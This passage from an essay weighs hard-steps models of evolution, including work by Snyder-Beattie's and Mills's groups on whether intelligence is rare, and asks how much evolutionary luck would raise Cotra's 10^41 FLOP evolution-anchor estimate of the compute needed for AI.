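The dates are strong evidence against very fast steps. If a step took a billion years, its average waiting time is unlikely to be only 100 million years. But the dates don't rule out very slow steps, for the same reason that we cannot tell hard locks apart. The average waiting time for each step could therefore still fall anywhere within roughly ten orders of magnitude, and the step would usually happen within the Earth's lifetime in only about one of them. The conclusion that intelligence is rare depends largely on the longest waiting time assumed to be possible.

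Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how low the upper limit would have to be to change the result. With three steps, the limit on each average waiting time would have to be about 40 billion years for even a 10% probability that the Earth had better than a one-in-ten chance of evolving intelligence. For a 50% probability, it would have to be about six billion years. They consider such limits unrealistic because some steps may have required many independent parts to come together by chance. If a step needs 100 parts, each equally likely to be right or wrong, the chance that all are right is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30.

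Snyder-Beattie's group had also tested the oxygen explanation, several years before Mills's group published its version. They assumed that two of the steps became possible only after oxygen levels had risen and vertebrates had reached land. This made fast steps more likely, but they still found a probability of over 60% that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. This result also depends on the assumed range. A biologist who expects each step to follow once the environment permits it would start with a much lower upper limit, and could conclude from the same fossils that intelligence is common. The group also found that the self-indication assumption reversed the result.

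Better dates for old fossils are unlikely to settle this. Even evidence that complex cells existed three billion years ago would not rule out an average waiting time of more than a trillion years. Finding a second, independent origin of life would be far more informative, because no selection effect requires there to be two. Mills and colleagues suggest looking at the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If they are right, oxygen should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, but it should be rare if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a fluke.

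### What luck adds to the computation

An engineer building AI can ignore any luck in the origin of life, photosynthesis or complex cells. Even if intelligence appears on fewer than one planet in a trillion, all the luck may have been in the chemistry of cells, before nervous systems evolved. Only luck in the evolution of nervous systems affects the evolution anchor, because Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP starts with the first neurons.

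Suppose the chance of getting from the first neurons to human intelligence in the time available was p. A programmer who reran the process would need 1/p attempts on average, so the total computation would rise from 10^41 to 10^41 / p FLOP. One published correction for luck is as large as six orders of magnitude, which corresponds to a chance of one in a million and a total of 10^47 FLOP. If a single hard step were responsible for odds that low, it would take about 600 trillion years on average.

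That correction assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning. A programmer could instead save the simulated world just before the difficult stretch and repeat only that part. Suppose all the luck came in the last six million years. Simulating ten million human brains for that long, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would take about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. A million attempts would therefore take about 2 × 10^42 FLOP, not counting the computation needed to simulate the apes' environment. This would raise Cotra's total by a factor of about 20 rather than a million.

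A sceptic can get close to the full six orders of magnitude only by arguing that the luck occurred over a long stretch of evolution involving a large share of the world's animals. The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants makes that unlikely for the period after their ancestors separated from ours. The most plausible remaining candidate is the origin of nervous systems, but artificial networks suggest that engineers don't need whatever luck that involved.
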